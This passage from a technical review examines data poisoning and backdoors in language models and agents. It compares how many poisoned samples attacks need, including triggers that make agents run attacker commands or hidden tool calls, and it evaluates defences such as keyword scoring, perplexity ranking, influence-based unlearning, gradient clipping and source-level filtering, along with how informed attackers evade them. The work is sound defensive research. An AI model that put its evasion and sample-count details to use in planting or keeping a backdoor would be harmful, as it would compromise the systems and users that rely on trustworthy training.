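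The amount of clean text a model had already been trained on also made little difference. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained them at the same learning rate on batches made entirely of poisoned samples. All three switched language reliably after only four steps, though these used about 4,100 samples, far more than 250.

In fine-tuning, too, a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned samples needed.

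### What further clean training removes

A backdoor must also survive any training that follows the poison. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned Pythia models until the language switch worked almost every time, then continued training them on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had distributed the poison, but they compared only three distributions and found no simple pattern. With one distribution, the success rate fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps.

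They also poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training schedule, then finished the schedule with clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of clean training lowered it by about the same amount. The model quickly stopped reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training therefore made the backdoor more precise before removing it, which helps an attacker who poisons early.

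Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much better. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples in a simulated alignment stage, teaching it to answer in English even when the question was in German. The attack's success rate fell almost to zero. This case favours the defender because the examples directly contradict the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does might not include such examples.

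Souly and colleagues cite a pretraining study in which backdoors that made models produce gibberish survived later fine-tuning and preference training, but backdoors that made them comply with harmful requests mostly disappeared. They did not show that their own 250-document backdoor would survive realistic fine-tuning and preference training.

### A higher threshold for a hidden action

Gibberish is easy to teach because the model only has to stop producing normal text. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) examined a more specific behaviour. Its backdoor makes an agent, a language model that acts through software tools, add a hidden tool call once the system date reaches a chosen year. In this scenario the attacker trains and publishes the model, which is model poisoning in Fendley and colleagues' terms. The paper's experiment on sample counts is still useful evidence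 here because it changes only the data and the random seed.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned samples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90 per cent of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned samples met this standard, even when poisoned samples made up nearly half of the training set. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned samples.

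Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the training data. Their data support a minimum number better than they support the claim that the share is irrelevant. When they grouped the runs by share, from lowest to highest, the backdoor installed in 0, 7, 46, 35, 48, 85 and 100 per cent of runs. The success rate clearly rose with the share, apart from one dip in a group of only 17 runs. Since the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, runs with more poisoned samples usually had a higher share of them too.

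Runs with more clean samples also trained for more steps, because every run went through its data twice. With 750 poisoned samples and the paper's usual batch size of 32, a run would take about 97 steps with 795 clean samples and 246 with 3,181. If the conjecture about gradient steps is right, the extra clean data would spread the poison over more steps, which could make up for the dilution. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they did not match the number of steps.

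Near the threshold, the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean samples reached success rates of 99.7, 99.6, 88.6 and 23.1 per cent, although their final training losses were almost identical. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how many poisoned samples an attack needs.

The share of poisoned samples had a clearer effect on whether the model performed the hidden action only when the trigger was present. When poisoned samples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on at most 2 per cent of ordinary requests, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned samples were the majority. The clean samples taught the model not to act without the trigger, and with too few of them it learned to act whether or not the trigger was present. With 795 clean samples, the median installed model performed the hidden action on 94 per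 cent of requests without the trigger.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the amount of clean data can matter when the number of poisoned samples is near the minimum an attack needs, and can have little effect above that minimum. In one experiment with 100,000 clean samples, 500 poisoned samples taught a model to answer someone called Michael in German, but 400 did not. In a separate test with batches of 128, adding clean samples weakened the effect of 500 poisoned ones. With 1,500 poisoned samples, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42 and 62 per cent for every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 samples. With 400,000 clean samples, a batch contained 0.48 poisoned samples on average, so the attack still worked when most batches contained none.

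*Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* offers an apparent counterexample. It studies poison that changes how favourably a model writes about a subject. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples as with twice as many of each, and the researchers conclude that the percentage of poisoned samples matters. But this result would also fit an attack that reaches its full effect with 2,000 poisoned samples. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires changing the percentage while keeping the number of poisoned samples fixed.

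### When 250 documents are not enough

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied a backdoor that makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on poisoned text, then put them through realistic later training, consisting of clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. After these stages, they gave each model 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted a prompt as a success if at least one attempt contained the command.

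In the main experiments, all models trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent, or about 500,000 documents, were poisoned. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary string in the user's own request, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string, averaged over three seeds. The success rates per attempt were 50.9 and 1.8 per cent. If the rare string had been equally likely to work on every prompt, about 40 per cent of prompts would have had at least one success. The backdoor must instead have worked fairly often on a few prompts and hardly ever on the rest.

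At poisoning rates of 0.01 per cent and below, the attack had almost no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model. With the rare string, it succeeded on 8 of 1,000 prompts (0.8 per cent) with 50,000 poisoned documents and on 14 (1.4 per cent) with 2,500. Each figure comes from one seed, so the difference is not evidence that fewer documents worked better. The command did not appear on the same tasks without the trigger, so a very weak backdoor probably still existed.

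Hu and colleagues also gave each model a corpus suited to its size, with 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively. In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, which covered all three sizes, the attack's success rate was zero. With 2,500 poisoned documents in the two smaller corpora, the rate was at most 0.1 per cent after the final stage.

The results with 50,000 poisoned documents are more erratic. With the rare string, success was 0.6 per cent for the smallest model (a poisoning rate of about 0.07 per cent), 20.8 per cent for the middle one (about 0.025 per cent) and 0.8 per cent for the largest (about 0.01 per cent). Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains this order. The middle model's result is also higher than in any of the three main runs at that size, which reached between 0.3 and 9.4 per cent with about ten times as many poisoned documents. Random variation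 between runs may be large enough to hide any effect of number or share.

These results are consistent with the near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found. Even if 250 documents fail at every size, the number needed could still be constant but much higher. To test this, researchers would have to find a count that works reliably on the smallest corpus and then use it, with several seeds, on the larger ones. The results do contradict any general claim that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document experiments, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours.

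The two pretraining studies differ in three ways that could explain the gap. Any gibberish counts as a success for the first backdoor, whereas the agent has to produce one exact command in a suitable situation. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish backdoor during pretraining, but Hu and colleagues' main results come after three further stages of clean training. Hu and colleagues' documents were also short, averaging only about 200 tokens, judging by the study's rates and counts. Document length can't explain the whole difference, though, because their 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250, and still had a much weaker effect.

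It is hard to tell whether the agents failed to learn the behaviour or learned it and then lost it. Even with 0.1 per cent poison and the rare string, the attack succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on the 4-billion-parameter models straight after pretraining, because the models had not yet learned the format of the test prompts. The success rate rose once fine-tuning taught them this format. With the ordinary string, it then stayed at 91 to 93 per cent through preference training and reinforcement learning. These later stages did not directly contradict the backdoor, unlike the simulated alignment that removed Pythia's language switch.

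At the same 0.1 per cent poisoning rate, success also varied with model size and with how the poisoned documents were written. With the ordinary string, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 and 92.7 per cent in the larger ones, although every corpus had the same size and amount of poison. When the poisoned documents were written differently, the success rate in the largest model was only 3.2 per cent.

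An attacker could conceivably reach such a rate. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's tokens, equivalent to about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a common pretraining corpus.

### Comparing the numbers across studies

In the table, "crafted" means the attacker optimised the samples with gradients or surrogate models, and "plain" means the attacker did not. Rates refer to samples unless the table gives another unit.

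| Task and study | Model | Poisoned samples | Training set | Rate | Success | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Dai and Chen | LSTM | 100 | 10,000 reviews | 1% | 82–96% | plain |
| Sentiment, Wallace and colleagues | RoBERTa | 50 | 67,439 sentences | 0.07% | 49% | crafted |
| Translation, Wallace and colleagues | transformer | 150 | 160,239 sentence pairs | 0.09% | over 40% | crafted |
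| Spoken digit, Aghakhani and colleagues | hybrid recogniser | about 388 | 8,623 recordings | 0.17% of audio | 26 of 30 attacks | crafted |
| Translation, Xu and colleagues | transformer | 2,048 | 29.6 million pairs | 0.007% | 53% | plain |
| Gibberish, Souly and colleagues | 600M transformer | 250 | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% of tokens | perplexity rises by over 200 | plain |
| Gibberish, Souly and colleagues | 13B transformer | 250 | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% of tokens | perplexity rises by over 200 | plain |
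| Hidden tool call, Pallakonda and colleagues | 4B transformer | under 750 | 795–3,181 clean samples | up to 49% | no run reaches 90% | plain |
| Hidden tool call, Pallakonda and colleagues | 4B transformer | 3,181 | 3,181 clean samples | 50% | 99.6% | plain |
| Agent command, rare string, Hu and colleagues | 4B transformer | 2,500 | 100 billion tokens | 0.0005% of tokens | 1.4% in 32 attempts | plain |
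| Agent command, rare string, Hu and colleagues | 4B transformer | about 500,000 | 100 billion tokens | 0.1% of tokens | 10.5% in 32 attempts | plain |

Only the two gibberish rows show the same attack on training sets of very different sizes. The poisoning rate for film reviews is about 6,000 times the rate for gibberish in the largest model, but the LSTM isn't necessarily 6,000 times as hard to poison, because nobody has tested whether 100 poisoned reviews would still work among millions.

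The success figures measure different things. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it causes one wrong label, an attack on a translation model must produce an exact phrase, and the agent test allows 32 chances. The spoken-digit figure is the share of separate attacks that succeeded. A rise in perplexity can't be converted into any of these rates.

The crafted text rows are also a poor guide to the smallest number of samples that could work, because leaving out the trigger weakened those attacks. Most of the numbers in the table are just the amounts researchers chose to test.

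### Whether a theory can predict the number

No published theory appears to predict how many samples a given backdoor needs. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) proposes scaling exponents that depend on the regime, and its main experiments use language models of four sizes. It expresses the amount of poison as a share of tokens. One of its tests compares the perplexity of poisoned and clean models on clean text. This comparison measures general damage, which may scale differently from a backdoor that appears only after a trigger.

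Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their own results with symbolic regression, a program that searches for equations matching the data. For one set of fine-tuning runs, with $n$ training samples of which $\beta$ are poisoned, the attack success rate is approximately

$$ASR = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

This formula gives 80 per cent success with about 30 poisoned samples when $n$ is 1,000, and with about 34 when $n$ is 100,000, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. The formula can never give more than 86 per cent, although one model in this series reached 96 per cent with 100 poisoned samples. It describes the experimental results but does not explain them, and Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or to the permitted operations can produce a different equation.

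A simple model can at least show when the count should matter and when the share should. Let $s$ be the strength of the link between trigger and behaviour. Each poisoned sample adds an amount $a$, and each training step removes a small fraction $\lambda$ of the current strength. If $N$ poisoned samples are spread evenly over $T$ steps, the final strength is about

$$s = aN\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

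When $\lambda T$ is small, $s$ is close to $aN$, so only the number of poisoned samples matters. At $\lambda T = 0.1$, the link keeps 95 per cent of the strength it would have without forgetting. When $\lambda T$ is large, $s$ is close to $aN/(\lambda T)$. Doubling the length of training then halves the strength, and for a fixed batch size the result depends on the share of samples that are poisoned.

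A rare trigger should have a small $\lambda$, because clean text hardly ever contains it and so training on that text does little to weaken the link. Correct translations of a common word such as "immigrant" should make $\lambda$ larger. This could explain why the gibberish attack needed a similar number of poisoned documents in every corpus, while Xu and colleagues' attack needed more poisoned examples when there were more correct ones.

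The model is too simple to match the measurements closely. Its constant $\lambda$ makes a backdoor fade exponentially after the poison stops, whereas the backdoors in Pythia faded roughly logarithmically. It also treats all poisoned samples as equally useful, even when they share a batch. Most importantly, it gives no value for $a$ or for the strength a particular behaviour requires, and these determine whether an attack needs 250 documents or 250,000.

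## Finding poisoned samples and limiting their effect

A defender can search the training data for poisoned samples or train the model in a way that limits the effect of any one sample. The most important measures of a search are recall, the share of poisoned samples it finds, and precision, the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

### Words that move the hidden state

Dai and Chen's trigger sentence appears in every poisoned review and strongly affects the LSTM's hidden state. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* uses both facts to find the poisoned reviews. The defender needs the training set and a model trained on it, but no trusted data and no knowledge of the trigger or the target label. The method assumes the attacker planted only one backdoor.

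The defender first scores every word $w_i$ in every training sample:

$$f(w_i) = \|h_i - h_{i-1}\|_\infty + \|h_T - h_T^{(-i)}\|_\infty$$

The first term is the change in the hidden state when the network reads the word. The second is the change in the final hidden state $h_T$ when the defender deletes the word and runs the text again. Both terms use the largest change in any single entry, which makes sense if an LSTM stores a trigger in only a few entries. The second term needs one extra run per word, or about 5.8 million runs for 25,000 film reviews averaging 231 words.

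The defender keeps the five highest-scoring words of each sample as its keywords and groups identical keywords from samples with the same label. If a keyword comes from $m$ of the $n$ training samples and has an average score of $\bar f$, its rank depends on

$$g = \bar f \cdot \log_{10} m \cdot \log_{10}\frac{(0.1\,n)^2}{m}$$

The defender then deletes every sample that has the top-ranked word among its keywords, and trains a new model on the rest.

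The two logarithms give more weight to words that are keywords in many samples, but not too many. Their product peaks at $m = 0.1n$, which is 2,500 for the film reviews. It reaches 96 per cent of the maximum for a trigger word that is a keyword in all 500 poisoned reviews, and 26 per cent for one that is a keyword in three reviews. If a word is a keyword in only one sample, $g$ is zero however high the word's score.

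The table shows the results for six trigger sentences on each dataset. The last column gives the share of samples that the method deleted when the data contained no poison.

| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Attack success after retraining | Clean data lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 98–100% | 90–100% | 10–15% | 0.9% |
| DBpedia | 98–100% | 99–100% | 0–2% | 6.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 92–100% | 100% | 1–3% | 2.5% |
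| Reuters | 95–100% | 99–100% | 0–12% | 2.0% |

The clean model misclassifies 13 per cent of film reviews, so ordinary errors could explain nearly all of the 10 to 15 per cent success on them. That success therefore probably doesn't show that the backdoor survived. The method's precision was lowest for a trigger whose top-ranked word was "late". This word also matters in some ordinary reviews, so the method deleted about 53 clean reviews along with the 500 poisoned ones.

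The method always picks a top word, so it deletes samples even from clean data. This lowered accuracy by three points on 20 Newsgroups and by one point or less on the other datasets. Scoring pairs of adjacent words instead reduced the loss of clean data to between 0.6 and 3.4 per cent, but the lowest recall fell to 83 per cent.

This defence should miss most of Wallace and colleagues' concealed samples, because they leave out the trigger's words and each started from a different sentence. Their substitute words might strongly affect the hidden state, but $g$ stays close to zero if each word appears in only one or two samples. The concealment may be imperfect, since the two sentiment samples that Wallace and colleagues print share an odd token. If many samples shared it, the defence could find those samples without finding the trigger.

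### Odd text and nearby embeddings

The concealed samples contain strings of unrelated words, so a language model should predict them poorly. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of each training sample and ranked the samples from highest to lowest. They excluded sentence fragments, which left 6,970 samples, 50 of them poisoned. A defender who inspected the top 622 would find 18 of the 50.

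Picking 622 samples at random would find four or five poisoned ones, so using perplexity helps. But 97 per cent of the inspected samples are clean, partly because film critics write complicated sentences. The defender needs a language model and time to read the samples, but no knowledge of the attack. Fluent poisoned samples, such as Xu and colleagues' false translations, would pass this check.

A defender who has discovered the trigger can search for poisoned samples more effectively. Wallace and colleagues took test sentences that contained the trigger and that the poisoned model had misclassified, then ranked the training samples by embedding distance to the nearest of these sentences. Inspecting the 1,555 closest samples found 42 of the 50 poisoned ones, compared with about 11 for a random search of the same size.

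The ranking uses embeddings from a model already trained on the poison, so defenders can use it to clean up after an attack but not to detect one before they notice the model behaving abnormally. Finding the last eight samples also takes a lot of work, since some poisoned samples turn up only after the defender has inspected up to half of the data. Both sets of figures are averages over three trigger phrases, and they measure how many poisoned samples were found, not how well the attack would still work with the rest.

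### Influence and unlearning

A defender can look for samples with an unusually large effect on the model instead of looking for strange text. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) applies this idea to models that summarise documents. The poisoned samples pair ordinary documents with summaries that reverse the document's sentiment, add abuse, change a fact or introduce a social bias. The attack uses no trigger because the attacker wants the model to write such summaries all the time.

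The defender fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and uses influence functions to estimate how much each sample affects the loss on 1,000 clean documents. Separate classifiers then check the 20 per cent of samples with the largest estimated effect, testing whether the summary contradicts the document's sentiment, is abusive, gets the document's facts wrong or describes some groups more negatively than others. The defender flags any sample with at least one of these problems.

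The defender then removes the effect of the flagged samples by gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha \sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla_\theta L_{train}(x_i;\theta_t)$$

This is ordinary training with the sign reversed. It runs for at most 50 steps with a small step size $\alpha$, and the defender goes back to an earlier checkpoint if summaries of clean documents get noticeably worse.

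In the main test, 10 per cent of the fine-tuning samples were poisoned. Across nine models and four kinds of poison, Thota and Nilizadeh report precision of 86 to 96 per cent and recall of 84 to 94 per cent. However, the first filter keeps only the 20 per cent of samples with the most influence. These included 71 to 86 per cent of the poisoned samples, and the second filter can't find the rest. The recall figures presumably cover only the samples that reached the second filter. If so, the whole procedure found about 60 to 80 per cent of the poisoned samples.

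Unlearning removed the unwanted behaviour in 85.3 per cent of cases on average and hardly changed the quality of clean summaries. Poisoning had made the models copy more sentences from the source, and unlearning reversed 92 to 96 per cent of this change in writing style. The abstract's figure of "up to 96%" refers to this reversal.

Deleting the poisoned samples and retraining from scratch removed the behaviour in every case. It took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for unlearning, so retraining looks like the better choice for these small models. The perfect result is odd if the defender deleted only the samples that the search had found. Perhaps the rest were too few to matter, or this baseline used the true list of poisoned samples. Unlearning makes more sense for larger models, where it took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours. The influence estimates for those models take another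 three hours, but the defender computes them only once.

The second filter requires the defender to know roughly what the attacker wants, since each check detects one kind of bad summary. The first filter would also have trouble detecting a backdoor, because it measures effects on clean documents, and a sample that changes the model's behaviour only after a rare trigger may have little effect on those. Other researchers' doubts about influence estimates in large models apply here too.

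Without the training data, a defender can only test the finished model. Thota and Nilizadeh slightly altered the opening sentences of documents and measured how much more often the summaries then left those sentences out. The relative increase averaged 3.0 for clean models and at least 8.2 for poisoned ones. A threshold of 7.5 separated them perfectly. But the paper's rule, the clean average plus two standard deviations, gives 6.0, so it is unclear how well 7.5 would work on models not used to choose it.

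### Training that limits the damage

A defender who can't find the poisoned samples can stop training early. In Wallace and colleagues' sentiment experiment, accuracy on clean sentences rose quickly, then levelled off, while the success of the plain attack with the film title kept climbing. Stopping before accuracy peaks therefore weakens the backdoor but loses a little accuracy.

It is hard to tell when to stop training, because the defender doesn't know the trigger, can't measure the attack's success, and can't identify a safe point from the training curves. Stopping early also wouldn't help against an attack that works within the first few hundred steps. Training for longer on clean data can help as well. Fendley and colleagues describe one such defence that worked quite well but needed extra clean data and computation. Wang and colleagues repeated clean translations for a similar purpose,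 though this can also lower quality.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tried to limit the poison at every step. They had noticed that poisoned samples tend to produce longer gradients than clean samples do, often pointing in a different direction. Their tool was differentially private gradient descent, an algorithm designed to keep a model from revealing individual training samples. For a batch of $B$ samples with gradients $g_i$, it replaces the average gradient with

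$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \|g_i\|/C)} + \text{noise}\right)$$

Clipping shortens any sample's gradient that is longer than $C$ to length $C$. The noise, whose size is proportional to $C$, obscures any direction that several poisoned samples share. Training for recurrent networks often clips the gradient of the whole batch instead, which shrinks clean and poisoned contributions by the same factor and leaves the poisoned samples' share unchanged.

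In one example, the gradient of a single poisoned sample was on average 7.5 times as long as that of a clean one. Clipping and noise reduced this ratio to 1.1. In a batch of 100, the poisoned sample's share of the total gradient length would fall from 7 to about 1 per cent.

Hong and colleagues tested the defence against clean-label, targeted poisoning of models the victim was retraining. The accuracy loss in the table is relative to the original accuracy. The logistic regression model classified purchase records, and the convolutional network classified CIFAR-10 images.

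| Attack | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, logistic regression | none | 47% | – |
| One sample, logistic regression | clipping | 9% | under 10% |
| One sample, convolutional network | none | 50% | – |
| One sample, convolutional network | clipping | 21% | 48% |
| One sample, convolutional network | clipping and noise | 21% | 15% |
| Several samples, logistic regression | none | 100% | – |
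| Several samples, logistic regression | clipping | at least 95% | about 1% |
| Several samples, logistic regression | clipping and noise | 7% | 75% |

Clipping works reasonably well against one poisoned sample, but an attacker can get around it by adding more. As Hong and colleagues tightened the clipping, the attacker needed more samples, with the average rising from 1.1 to 5.4. Only heavy noise stopped the attack, and it also ruined the model. The defence also failed against one attack on overall accuracy, in which the attacker added thousands of identical, unrealistic samples.

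None of these tests used a sequence model. Hong and colleagues' gradient measurements also give some reason to doubt that clipping works against backdoors in particular. When they planted an image backdoor, the poisoned gradients were large at first but shrank as the network learned the trigger, so clipping would reduce them less and less. On text, clipping would also limit the influence of rare but legitimate samples, because the model predicts those poorly too.

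### Attackers who know the defence

All these defences rely on some pattern in the attack, such as a repeated word or large gradients. An attacker who knows the defence can try to avoid that pattern, so a fair test has to include such attackers. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that researchers almost never test against them. Over 73 per cent of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of small images. When Abad and colleagues repeated some of the tests with harder images and better-informed attackers, the defences did much worse than in their published results.

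Some recent work on language tests defences against informed attackers. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison evenly over samples with high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4 to 73.8 per cent. In their table, unlearning still removed 89.2 per cent of the unwanted behaviour, compared with 90.5 per cent for the standard attack. But the paper's introduction puts this figure at 78 to 82 per cent for informed attackers, so it is unclear how much they weaken the defence.

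*Probe before You Talk* (2025) tested a defence that screens a trained language model's inputs for triggers. An attacker who knew about the defence used fewer poisoned samples, which should make the link between trigger and behaviour less conspicuous. The defence reportedly remained effective, and the attack weakened as the number of poisoned samples fell. This is encouraging, although using fewer poisoned samples is a fairly mild adaptation.

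Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result in *Phantom Transfer*. Their poison makes a language model favour a person, country or religion, yet the poisoned answers don't openly mention the subject. Even with the unrealistic advantage of knowing how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, a language model acting as judge flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned samples. In total they tried eleven defences that act on the data, and none stopped the attack consistently.

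The judge and a word-frequency filter each caught every sample of a conventional backdoor that used a rare inserted word. But the new poison seems to act through many slight choices of wording, so no single sample looks suspicious.

Rewriting every answer with another model could help more than the "marginal" reductions Draganov and colleagues describe. In one case, GPT-4.1 Mini named the promoted person as its favourite on 78 per cent of questions after the defender deleted a random tenth of the data, and on 24 per cent after rewriting. In another case, rewriting made no improvement.

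The setting also favours the attacker. Unless stated otherwise, the experiments poisoned every training sample, so deleting 6 per cent of the samples still left only poisoned ones. The attack weakened when clean samples were added. The results are therefore strong evidence about the risk from an untrustworthy dataset supplier, but weaker evidence about the risk from a few hundred poisoned documents in a web crawl.

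Draganov and colleagues recommend examining the trained model as well as the data, but their tests had mixed results. Asking the models direct questions raised suspicion in every test of the standard attack, but also in 30 per cent of tests of a clean model. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger, and an automated auditing tool barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

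### Filtering 100 million documents

When poisoned documents are very rare, even a good filter can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones. Suppose that 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million are poisoned, and that a filter catches 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. It flags 225 poisoned documents and about 100,000 clean ones, so one flagged document in 445 is poisoned. At a minute per document, checking them all would take about 1,670 hours. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the filter would have to wrongly flag no more than about one clean document in 444,000.

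The defender could instead delete everything the filter flags without reading it. This removes 0.1 per cent of the corpus and leaves 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A filter with very low precision can still protect the model if its recall is 90 per cent. But nobody can measure recall on an attack they haven't seen, and an attacker who expects such a filter can place 2,500 documents so that 250 survive.

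Real filters may also flag far more clean text than this. When Draganov and colleagues' judge screened for suspicious themes with no information about the attack, it flagged 7.8 per cent of a clean dataset, which would be 7.8 million documents here. Some kinds of text would also be lost more than others. Wallace and colleagues' perplexity ranking put complicated prose near the top, and deleting such text could make a model worse at that kind of writing.

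Records of where each document came from make the same filter much more useful, because the defender can count flags by source. If all 250 poisoned documents came from one website with 1,000 pages, the filter would flag about 226 of its pages, whereas a clean site of that size would average one. The defender could then drop the whole site, including the 25 poisoned pages the filter missed. If the attacker instead placed one document on each of 250 such sites, each site would average about two flags, which is too common on clean sites to be good evidence of poisoning.

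Wallace and colleagues call for such records because they also help trace bias and poor quality in a dataset. After training, a developer who discovers a backdoor and finds one of the documents behind it can use the records to look up what else came from the same source, and retrain without it.
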